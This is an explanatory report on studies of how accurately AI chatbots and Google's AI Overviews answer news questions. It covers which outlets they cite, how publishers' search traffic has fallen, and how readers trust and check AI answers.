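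*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's search summaries on medical questions, shows how an AI judge can shift a result. The researchers used a model called HallOumi to decide whether the pages Google cited supported each statement. When human coders checked some of its verdicts, they disagreed with 19 of them, and in 16 of those they found support the model had missed. The researchers therefore treated HallOumi's support rates as lower bounds and also calculated a corrected rate. Forum AI's judge is a different model and could be too strict or too lenient.

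Human judges also vary, which probably explains part of the spread between broadcasters in the EBU study. They can at least explain their verdicts to colleagues who disagree, but they work slowly, so tests with human judges tend to have fewer questions.

### The same question on different days

Most of these tests record what a chatbot answered on one occasion. The Tow Center's researchers warned that anyone who reran their prompts would probably get different outputs. Full Fact measured this variation by asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, which would make about 7,700 answers if each chatbot got each question once a day.

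Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* sets out five criteria by which its staff scored the answers:

- Factuality: whether the claims were accurate
- Transparency: whether the chatbot gave good sources and admitted uncertainty
- Timeliness: whether the information was current
- Consistency: whether the answer stayed materially the same over time and across different wordings
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions were balanced and avoided amplifying misinformation

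Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive civic questions. But several gave one rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports some of their mistakes. On 15 September, DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. When asked about England's last major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European title. A researcher who asked only once could have marked the same model right or wrong, depending on the day.

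Gemini made one of its errors in a calculation. Full Fact had asked how many migrants reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210. That total included arrivals on 1 August, so the result covered one day too many. Most of the other answers gave the right figure. A reader would have had no reason to doubt Gemini's number, because it looked as precise as an official statistic.

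Error rates also depend on which version of the product is tested. In its separate trial of false claims, Full Fact used the models through an API, a connection for software developers. OpenAI objected that this was not the normal ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts had linked to social media posts when the underlying images or videos would have been more useful. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Both companies had a fair point about the product. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then Gemini may have been able to find Full Fact's own articles.

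### One answer under different rules

The main tests differ in almost every way that could affect their results. The figures in the table are failure rates unless labeled otherwise.

| Test | Products and date | Task | Judge | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | Eight search tools, free and paid, February 2025 | Identify an article from an excerpt | Researchers | Wrong article, publisher or address | 37% to 94% |
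| EBU | Four free assistants, May to June 2025 | Answer common questions about the news | Journalists | A significant issue on any of five criteria | 45% |
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, August 2025 | Respond to prompts about false claims | NewsGuard | False information or no answer | 35% |
| Roy | Seven chatbots, September 2025 | Summarize the day's five main stories | Roy | No link to an article, or a summary that didn't match it | 63% of links; 54% of summaries with a working article link |
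| Suzgun and colleagues | Six assistants with search, February 2026 | Choose one of five answers about same-day news | Answer key | Wrong option | 4% to 31% |
| Forum AI | Four chatbots, published May 2026 | Answer questions about elections | Its own AI model | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Six chatbots with search, July 2026 | Answer questions about state propaganda | NPR | Anything less than a full debunk | About 25% |
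| Full Fact | Five chatbots, July to September 2026 | Answer 22 questions every day | Fact-checkers and data scientists | Faults on five criteria | Often accurate, sometimes outdated or inconsistent |

An invented answer shows how much a test's rules affect its error rate. Suppose a Harwick resident hears a rumour that the incinerator project has been scrapped and asks an assistant whether it's true. The assistant replies, "No. According to the *Harwick Courier*, a judge has suspended the permit until a hearing in March. Campaigners called the ruling a total victory." The answer links to the *Courier*'s home page.

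| Rules | Verdict on the answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Correct | It gives the right month for the hearing |
| NPR and NewsGuard | Debunk | It rejects the rumour at once and explains what happened |
| Tow Center | Partially incorrect | It names the right publisher but gives the wrong address |
| EBU | Significant issue | It has no link to a specific page |
| Forum AI | Possible failure | It quotes the campaigners and leaves out the operator's plan to appeal |
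| Full Fact | Depends on the other days | A different answer tomorrow would be inconsistent |

All these verdicts are defensible. The resident asked whether the incinerator had been scrapped, and she got the right answer. But that answer serves her badly if she wants to read the details of the judgment or know whether the operator accepts it. The same assistant can therefore have a low error rate on a multiple-choice test and a high one when journalists grade it.

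### Google's search summaries

Google's AI Overviews probably reach people who would never open a chatbot, so their accuracy matters. NPR's test is the most direct independent measure of it on current events. An overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the falsehood most of the time. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries failed to debunk the falsehood. The search engine DuckDuckGo came between the two. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries, and those may have appeared for easier or harder questions than Google's did.

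Google told NPR that such questions are "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. The first objection is reasonable because people mostly ask search engines about other things, and the test can't show how often an ordinary news search produces a false summary.

Other researchers have tested AI Overviews on far more questions, but not specifically on news. The AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches on behalf of the *New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The questions came from a standard test of factual knowledge. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* puts the share of correct answers at 85% in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between those dates.

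Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. With Gemini 2 they failed to do so for 37% of those answers, and with Gemini 3 for 56%, as The Decoder reports. Multiplying the figures shows how the two trends combine:

- Gemini 2: 85% correct × 63% supported = about 54% both correct and supported
- Gemini 3: 91% correct × 44% supported = about 40% both correct and supported

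Google's summaries therefore became more accurate, but their answers became harder for readers to verify. The figures may understate how often the cited sources supported the answers, because Oumi used a judge model called HallOumi++, and the medical study found that a related model often missed support that human coders could see. Oumi did adjust its estimates for the judges' error rates, which its staff had verified by hand. Google said Oumi's study had "serious holes".

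*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, found that the cited sources failed to support nearly one in nine claims, a much lower figure than Oumi's 56%. The researchers counted individual claims, while Oumi counted whole answers. If an overview makes seven claims and each has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − (8/9)⁷, or about 56%. The match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different questions and judges, but the calculation shows that both figures could be right.

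The number of errors people see is even less certain. A *New York Times* article, reprinted in the Miami Herald, used Oumi's results to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers. The estimate therefore seems to assume that every search produces an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that they appear for only some searches, so the true number would be lower at the same error rate. A test of factual trivia also can't establish that rate for people's real searches, which may be easier or harder.

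### Signs of improvement since early 2025

Some evidence suggests that AI answers about the news have become more accurate. The share of faulty answers to the BBC's questions fell from 51% to 37% between its two tests, though both the questions and the products had changed. In early 2025, most of the tools the Tow Center tested couldn't identify an article that Google found easily. A year later, the best assistants correctly answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions on same-day news. Better search probably contributed to that, but nobody gave the newer assistants the Tow Center's task.

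NewsGuard's work appears to offer a closer comparison. The ten chatbots it tested in August 2025 gave false information in 35% of answers, and the six in NPR's July 2026 test failed to give a full debunk about 25% of the time. But NPR's test left out the two chatbots that had done worst in 2025, Inflection's (57%) and Perplexity (47%). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 31%. NPR also didn't ask any questions that imitated a propagandist seeking help. These changes could account for most or even all of the apparent improvement.

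Oumi ran the same test twice, and its results are the best evidence that one product, Google's AI Overviews, became more accurate. But the test covered general knowledge, and AI Overviews could have improved at that without improving at news.

No one seems to have repeated a news test unchanged, and doing so would be hard. Last year's questions are no longer about current events, and companies may already have dealt with the failures. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google also said some of its responses had changed. A second test with the same questions would show better results even if nothing else about the products had improved.

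New questions avoid that problem but may be easier or harder than the old ones. Researchers could also put each new set to an older model to see how much of a change in error rates came from the questions. NewsGuard gives its prompts to researchers on request, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, so others could attempt this comparison. Full Fact plans to publish more assessments over the next year. If it keeps its method and some of its questions, it could provide the first real trend in error rates for news and civic information.

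AI assistants still make errors about facts that change. In May 2025 three assistants told broadcasters that the late Pope Francis was still pope, and in September 2026 DeepSeek was still naming a prime minister who had left office in July. Full Fact also found that Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly support as £8.86, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

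## Whose reporting do AI answers use and leave out?

A reader who suspects that a benefit rate is outdated can easily check it, but has less to go on when every fact in an answer is right and the assistant has left something out. Suppose the Harwick resident asks whether the incinerator would be safe, and her assistant finds a council statement and the campaigners' page but not the *Courier*'s report. It writes, "The council says its air-quality study found no danger. Campaigners say the emissions would harm children." Both sentences report their sources accurately, but she would think the dispute was still open and wouldn't learn that a judge had just called the council's study "too thin to rely on".

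Leaving out the *Courier* would have done no harm if the assistant had used another outlet's full account of the ruling. An omission misleads her only when the missing outlet reported something the others didn't, and that is more likely to happen if the same outlets are repeatedly left out.

### One hundred news queries

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links to see which outlets the tools cited. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC*. IPPR switched off personalization and counted only links in the text of an answer, because an assistant may not have used the pages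 it lists at the end. Google showed an overview for 61 of the queries, so its percentages are based on those 61.

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) gives the share of answers that cited each outlet, and Tobitt gives each top outlet's share of all links to news organisations.

| Tool | Top news source | Answers citing it | Its share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The *Guardian* | 58% | 27% | 0% |
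| Gemini | The *Guardian* | 53% | 37% | 0% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |

On average, 34% of a tool's news links went to a single outlet. ChatGPT's next most common sources were Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*. It cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of answers, the broadcaster GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. This choice of sources could tilt answers on disputed subjects, because those four outlets lean right and the *Guardian* leans left. IPPR counted links but did not assess the answers for slant.

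IPPR announced its study by saying that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. The claim is true, but GB News appeared in only three answers and the BBC in none, so a single citation would have put any outlet ahead of the BBC. The BBC's absence is hard to explain by chance, since it was the top source for two of the other tools. IPPR calls the experiment small-scale, and its full report, *AI's got news for you* (2026), warns that an AI tool's choice of sources can change overnight.

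Readers can also get the same news from answers that don't cite the BBC. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude never cited the BBC but still got most answers right. Readers therefore lose least from the BBC's absence on big national stories, which other outlets also cover, and most on its own investigations and interviews.

AI answers may not draw on fewer sources than the search results they replace. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared the sites that overviews cited in March and April 2026 with the first page of ordinary results for the same trending American searches. The five most common sites supplied 20% of the overviews' citations, but 47% of the ordinary links. The cited sites were also more credible on average, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only about half of the ordinary links and 60% of the citations had scores. Just over half of the searches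 were about sport, and the most cited site was YouTube, so these results don't contradict IPPR's finding about British news. They suggest that whether AI answers use a narrow range of sources depends on the subject and on what the answers are compared with.

### Crawlers, contracts and rankings

The BBC appeared in more than half of Google's AI Overviews but in none of the answers from Gemini, which is also Google's. The likely reason is that the BBC turns away AI companies in its robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want and the pages they should avoid. Google let publishers withdraw from Gemini without affecting their place in Search, but they could leave AI Overviews only by giving up some visibility in ordinary search results. Regulators have since taken up this problem.

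In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI said it also respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that don't want ChatGPT to use their content. It added that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and that OpenAI was the only major AI company with partnerships with leading UK publishers.

Robots.txt is only a request, however, and a crawler can ignore it. The BBC blocks Perplexity too, and in June 2025 it threatened to sue the company for using its content without permission. Perplexity was still citing the BBC in more than a third of its answers that autumn. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for many websites, accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has changed its agreements with outside companies that crawl the web so that those companies respect it too. An assistant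 could also find a BBC story through a copy or an excerpt on another site, but IPPR's count of links to the BBC would not include that.

Licensing deals may affect which outlets an assistant cites. OpenAI pays the *Guardian* for the right to use short summaries and extracts of its articles in ChatGPT, with credit. The *Guardian* was ChatGPT's top source by a wide margin. The deal may have contributed to this, but it can't explain why Gemini cited the *Guardian* almost as often. Part of the *Guardian*'s lead may come from rivals such as the BBC blocking AI crawlers, which leaves assistants to use other sources. IPPR's study can't separate these causes. Doing so would require comparing the same outlet's citations before and after a deal, with the crawler rules unchanged.

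The search system chooses among the pages an assistant may use. Google says that its overviews rely on the ranking systems of ordinary Search, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 29.8% of the sites the overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query. The researchers infer that Google selects sources for overviews differently. The query fan-out could also explain the gap, because a page that ranks poorly for the user's own words could rank first for one of the related searches.

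Google also decides when to show an overview. In the same study, one appeared for 13.7% of all searches but only 7.5% of political ones. Google says it limits them on sensitive and fast-moving topics, but it doesn't publish its criteria. This caution probably prevents some errors, and it also means political reporting loses fewer clicks to overviews than reporting on other subjects does.

### The cost of blocking and of not blocking

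The BBC is absent from ChatGPT partly because it refused to let OpenAI use its journalism, and OpenAI complied. It would be unfair to criticize AI companies both for taking journalism without permission and for accepting a refusal. The BBC's refusal is also reasonable, since a publisher that lets AI crawlers in without a contract gives away its work. IPPR accepts both points. Its main objection is that the UK's most widely used AI tool doesn't cite the country's most trusted newsroom.

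A small paper has a harder choice. If the *Courier* blocks an assistant, the assistant can still answer from the regional broadcaster's rewrite of the *Courier*'s story, and the *Courier* loses both the reader and the credit. If it allows the assistant to use its reporting, it may get a citation but no payment. It has little bargaining power because its refusal hardly affects the quality of the answers. That is the case for the collective licensing IPPR recommends, in which many publishers would negotiate together. IPPR also worries that separate deals favour large publishers. In *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?*, the Public Interest News Foundation warns that local outlets outside these systems could become nearly invisible.

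Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of the top publishers began blocking AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Within six weeks of a block, visits to those publishers had fallen by about 7% relative to publishers that had not blocked crawlers.

Some of that fall could be missing bot visits, so the researchers also checked a panel of American households whose browsing a research company records. Visits by these people fell by about 7% too, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Zhao and Berman suspect that publishers lost readers because chatbots stopped mentioning them. But the loss seems large for six weeks, given how few readers chatbots were sending to news sites at the time. The main analysis also ends in May 2024, before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, so it is weak evidence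 of how many readers a publisher would lose from a block today.

### From fewer clicks to less reporting

When a reader clicks through to the *Courier*, the paper can show her advertisements, ask her to subscribe or sign up for its newsletter, and learn what she reads. If the AI answer satisfies her and she doesn't click, the paper can do none of this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cited, so the publishers of those pages lose money directly when a reader doesn't visit. Sending a reporter to court costs the same however many people click, but the paper has less money to pay for it when fewer do.

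How much traffic a site loses depends on how much of it comes from search and how often overviews appear. Suppose the *Courier* gets 100,000 visits a month, 40,000 of them from Google, and overviews appear on the searches behind 30% of those 40,000. If the overviews remove 40% of the clicks on such searches, the paper loses 40,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 4,800 visits a month, or just under 5% of its total. A recipe site could lose more than a third if nearly all its readers come from Google and their searches nearly always trigger overviews.

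Some companies say this has already cost jobs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews did not launch until May 2024, so they can't have caused all of that fall. Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. These are companies' own explanations for decisions that usually have several causes. Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers were cutting editorial recruitment more than other hiring in the first years after ChatGPT's release, and the share of job advertisements for editorial work rose.

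### What publishers have lost so far

The best evidence that AI answers cause a loss of clicks is a randomized experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, and people who couldn't made 0.61. The overviews reduced clicks by about 38%, an estimate the researchers later revised to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

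Google has claimed that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left at once, and found no difference between the groups. People with overviews also didn't rate their searches as better or easier, and they clicked on Google's advertisements as often as before. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and searched for whatever they liked, so the effect on news searches, or on phones, could be larger or smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) studied only Wikipedia, comparing its English articles with the same articles in other languages, and found a traffic loss of about 15%, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

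News industry figures show how far traffic has fallen, but not why. The main figures come from Chartbeat, which measures visits for publishers; Define Media Group, which helps American publishers attract search traffic; and Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites. Press Gazette published them in Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026), *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (2026) and *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’* (2026).

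| Source of the data | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat, more than 2,500 sites | Visits from Google search worldwide, year to November 2025 | −33% |
| Chartbeat | The same, United States only | −38% |
| Chartbeat | The same, Europe only | −17% |
| Define Media Group, 64 US publishers | Clicks from Google search since AI Overviews launched in 2024 | −42% |
| Similarweb, US newspapers | Visits from Google search, 2025 against 2024 | −11% |
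| Similarweb, US "world news and media" sites | The same | +4% |
| Chartbeat | Visits to publishers from all sources, 2025 against 2024 | −6% |

The most quoted of these figures is Chartbeat's, which shows search traffic falling by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, but the starting point may exaggerate the fall. Chartbeat also reports that search traffic in November 2025 was only 21% lower than in May 2023. Both figures can be right only if traffic rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, and people search for news more than usual during elections. The same calculation for the United States alone gives a rise of about 26%, which fits the idea that the election raised traffic.

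The experiment also suggests that overviews alone can't account for the largest falls. They appeared on about 42% of the participants' searches. If they remove 40% of the clicks on those searches, and the other searches normally lead to about as many clicks each, the total loss is roughly 0.42 × 0.40, or 17%. A publisher could lose 42% of its search traffic this way only if overviews appeared on practically every search that used to bring it readers. Changes to Google's ranking system and people using chatbots or TikTok instead of search engines probably also contributed.

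The losses also vary by type of article. Among Define's 15 largest brands, search traffic to explainers, how-to guides and product reviews fell 40% between November 2024 and early 2026, while search traffic to breaking news rose 2%. Breaking news gained far more readers from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. The money that explainers and reviews earn can help pay for court reporting, so losing their readers could reduce that reporting too.

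Publishers describe the damage differently to different audiences. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Carly Steven, who runs the *Daily Mail*'s search strategy, told Press Gazette that the effect on its total traffic "remains small". Both statements can be true, because the first is a worst case, presumably for searches with an overview, and more than half of the *Mail*'s users go straight to its site. Other companies have reported large overall falls, including Ziff Davis, a big American digital publisher, which says its referrals from Google search fell by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

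Assistants send publishers very few readers to make up for these losses. ChatGPT displays citations and direct links, as OpenAI points out, but it accounted for only 0.02% of publishers' referral traffic in Chartbeat's data, despite rapid growth, and Perplexity accounted for 0.002%. Even the links inside AI Overviews attracted only about 8% of the clicks that Agarwal and Sen recorded.

### What executives expect

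The 43% figure often cited alongside these losses is a forecast. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), 280 media leaders from 51 countries expected to lose an average of 43% of their search traffic over the next three years. About a fifth of them expected to lose more than 75%. They know their own businesses well, but they also have reason to sound alarmed while they are asking governments to make AI companies pay. Their average forecast is lower than the recent trend would suggest, since about 70% of search traffic would be gone after three years if it kept falling by a third every year.

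Few respondents expect licensing to fill the gap. Just over two thirds thought AI deals would bring in some money within three years, but most of those expected the income to be minor, and a fifth of all respondents expected nothing. Agarwal and Sen add that a licence fee can replace lost advertising revenue but not the readers who would have become subscribers, and that it could leave publishers financially dependent on Google. If good publishers withdrew their work instead, AI answers would probably get worse, because the assistants would have to use whatever was left.

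## Do readers notice the errors, and whom do they blame?

The harm a false answer does depends on how many people read it and whether they realise it is false. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10% of people across 48 countries and territories use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, so most users presumably also get news elsewhere and have some chance of catching a mistake.

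Use doubled within a year in South Korea (to 14%) and Greece (to 12%) but did not rise in the United States, France, Germany or the UK. The UK had the lowest use in the survey, at 4%, although British newsrooms and fact-checkers have exposed many of the best-known errors.

The Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2025. In February 2026, 13% told Pew that they used chatbots to get news, according to the Social Science Research Council. Three months later, only 7% told Gallup that they relied on AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and information, as Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports. These figures probably differ because the questions were worded differently, since relying on a tool is a stronger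 claim than using it.

Far more people see AI summaries in search results, often without choosing to. In August 2025, 65% of American adults saw them at least sometimes, and another 13% weren't sure how often they did, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. In February 2026, 60% of adults and 72% of those under 30 said they read the summaries, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

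These figures cover searches on every subject, so they overstate exposure to AI-written news. When the Reuters Institute tried British searches about the war in Iran, Google showed an overview for background questions but not for the latest news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey that gives a closer measure. In it, 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week, though some of those summaries were probably on news organisations' own sites.

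### Trust among users and non-users

Only 20% of the Reuters Institute's respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is much higher among people who use chatbots (44%) than among those who don't (17%). Users may have learned from experience that the answers are usually good, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been the ones who started using them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, and neither would show that the trust is deserved.

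The BBC's audience research, published alongside the EBU study in October 2025, found much more confidence in AI summaries. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, "completely trust" AI to produce accurate summaries of information, according to the EBU report's foreword. The sample was 2,000 people across the UK, according to Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*.

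The BBC found that a third of British adults completely trust AI summaries, but the Reuters Institute found that only 6% of people in the UK trust answers from chatbots. Both samples had about 2,000 people, so chance can't explain the gap, and the word "completely" should have made the BBC's figure lower. The gap is probably due to the BBC asking about summaries of information, which could include a long email or a recipe, while the Reuters Institute asked about news. American opinion of search summaries is closer to the lower figure. Of those who have seen them, 53% have at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trust it a lot. The BBC's result is therefore weak evidence that a third of British adults would believe whatever an assistant told them about the news.

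### Four percent or 42 percent

A reader who doubts an answer can follow its links. In a survey of 27 countries and territories, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a figure of 4% under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", but that is a share of everyone surveyed, including the great majority who never use chatbots for news. The two figures agree, because about 9% of people in those places use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is just under 4%.

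Both figures are self-reported. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the survey, warns in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026) that people may not remember what they did or may give the answer that sounds more respectable.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. Reeves (2026) presents the results for the AOP in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 41% for one without AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 25% of AI users verify source from chatbots despite hallucinations*.

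People click less often than these answers suggest. TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* reports on a Pew study that tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults.

| Source | What it measured | Chatbot | Search with an AI summary | Search without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Users who say they always or often click | 42% | 44% for search of any kind | 44% for search of any kind |
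| Reeves and The Brussels Times | People who say they would click at least one link | 26% | 34% | 41% |
| TheWrap | Visits in which someone clicked an ordinary result | Not measured | 8% | 15% |

The last row counts visits and the others count people, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who clicks on one search in ten could honestly tell Ipsos that she would click. Readers would need the links inside the summary to check it, but they clicked one in only 1% of visits. Pew's comparison can't prove that summaries cause people to click less, since summaries may appear on searches that need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen's randomized experiment is better evidence that summaries reduce clicks.

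Even those who click through are often not checking anything. Among chatbot users who click, 51% want more detail, 44% want to verify the news and 43% want to find out about the source. Search and social media users are more likely to want detail and less likely to be verifying, so chatbot users seem somewhat warier. But a third of chatbot users also use chatbots to assess the reliability of a news source. This is a poor way to catch a chatbot's own error, because the chatbot may repeat the search that caused the mistake.

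### Errors that readers think they see

About half of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, according to the Pew Research Center. This includes 16% who see it often or extremely often. Another 22% rarely or never see any, and 29% aren't sure. Pew also found that 24% find it easy to tell what is true, 33% find it difficult, and 42% don't know.

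So readers do suspect errors, but their suspicions are a poor measure of how well they spot them. Pew could not check whether the news people thought was inaccurate really was. Someone who didn't know that Andy Burnham had become prime minister could easily think a correct answer was wrong.

Many readers are probably missing errors too. In the EBU study, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. At that rate, someone who asked ten questions would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one such answer. Some of the 22% who say they rarely or never see inaccurate news may ask very few questions, or easier ones than the EBU did, but some have probably been misled.

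Younger users report more errors. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 59% of those under 30 at least sometimes see news they think is inaccurate, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Younger users may be better at spotting mistakes, or they may ask more questions and so see more of them. In the BBC's research, young people were also the most trusting. The two findings are compatible, since a person can run into errors every week and still think the tool is right most of the time.

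The cases on record suggest that people notice an error mainly when they already know the story. A journalist spotted the false report of Netanyahu's arrest, and a *Washington Post* columnist caught the mangled summary of his own paper's alerts. The BBC searched its own articles for the wording of a council's statement about the Birmingham bin strike and found that Perplexity had invented it. A reader who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer is much less able to spot an error.

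Measuring detection properly would take an experiment. Researchers could randomly give 50 people an accurate summary of the *Courier*'s incinerator story and another 50 a version that falsely says the judge has scrapped the project, then ask everyone whether the summary contains a mistake. If 20 people object to the false version, the detection rate appears to be 40%. But if 15 people also object to the accurate one, most of those objections come from general suspicion, and readers can barely tell the two versions apart. None of the surveys described here included such a comparison. Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and people's ratings of their searches, which can't show whether anyone noticed a false statement.

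### The name beside the answer

People seem much more likely to believe an AI answer when it cites a newsroom they know and trust. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the AOP's survey, more than 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited. That fell to about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and to around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

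Reeves concludes that publishers' brands make AI answers more believable. His organisation has a reason to stress this, because its members want AI companies to pay for their work. The result is also a correlation, and people who trust the BBC may be more trusting in general and believe more answers whatever source is named. Still, the gap between 90% and 25% is so wide that the cited name probably accounts for some of it.

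If so, it should help false answers as much as true ones. If the assistant that blamed toxic emissions for the Harwick ruling had added "according to the *Harwick Courier*", the paper's most loyal readers would have had the strongest reason to believe it, and some of them would have looked no further. The Brussels Times reports that people in the same survey were most likely to look no further when they strongly trusted the source (35%) or strongly distrusted it (32%). Assistants do name the wrong sources, as Gemini often did in the EBU study.

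The AOP's published percentages don't separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so they don't show whether a citation raises trust even when the source doesn't support the claim. The Harwick experiment could be extended to test this by showing some readers of the false summary a link to the *Courier*'s real report, some a link to an irrelevant page and some no link. If the irrelevant link raised belief as much as the real one, readers would be responding to the presence of a citation without checking it.

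### Warnings that people overlook

Most assistants display a notice that they can make mistakes, but 37% of people in the AOP's survey did not realise that AI can make errors. Awareness was highest among younger users, and almost half of those aged 45 to 54 didn't know. The notices may have informed some of the other 63%, but there is no way to tell from the survey, because it had no comparison group that never saw one.

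Readers who know that errors are possible may not act any differently, either. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't show them which answers to check, and it could make them doubt accurate ones. In Gallup's poll, 39% of Americans said they would lose trust in information if they knew AI had been used to produce it. A reader who distrusted everything equally would believe fewer facts as well as fewer falsehoods. An experiment on warnings would therefore have to test whether they lower belief in false summaries more than in true ones.

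### Blame for the newsroom

When an error does come to light, the BBC's research suggests that the newsroom shares the blame. According to the EBU report, 42% of UK adults would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Ponsford gives the answers on responsibility:

- 36% think AI providers should make sure that responses are accurate
- 31% want the government or a regulator to make rules and enforce them
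- 23% think a news provider is responsible for whatever appears under its name, even if an AI summary introduced the mistake

In what seems to have been a separate question, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. This figure may be higher only because people find it easier to agree with a statement than to pick the newsroom over an AI company. On either measure, a sizeable minority would hold a newsroom responsible for words it didn't write. The BBC had faced this risk when Apple's false headlines carried the BBC's name. The BBC also has an interest in the result, since it wants AI companies to answer for their errors and regulators to act.

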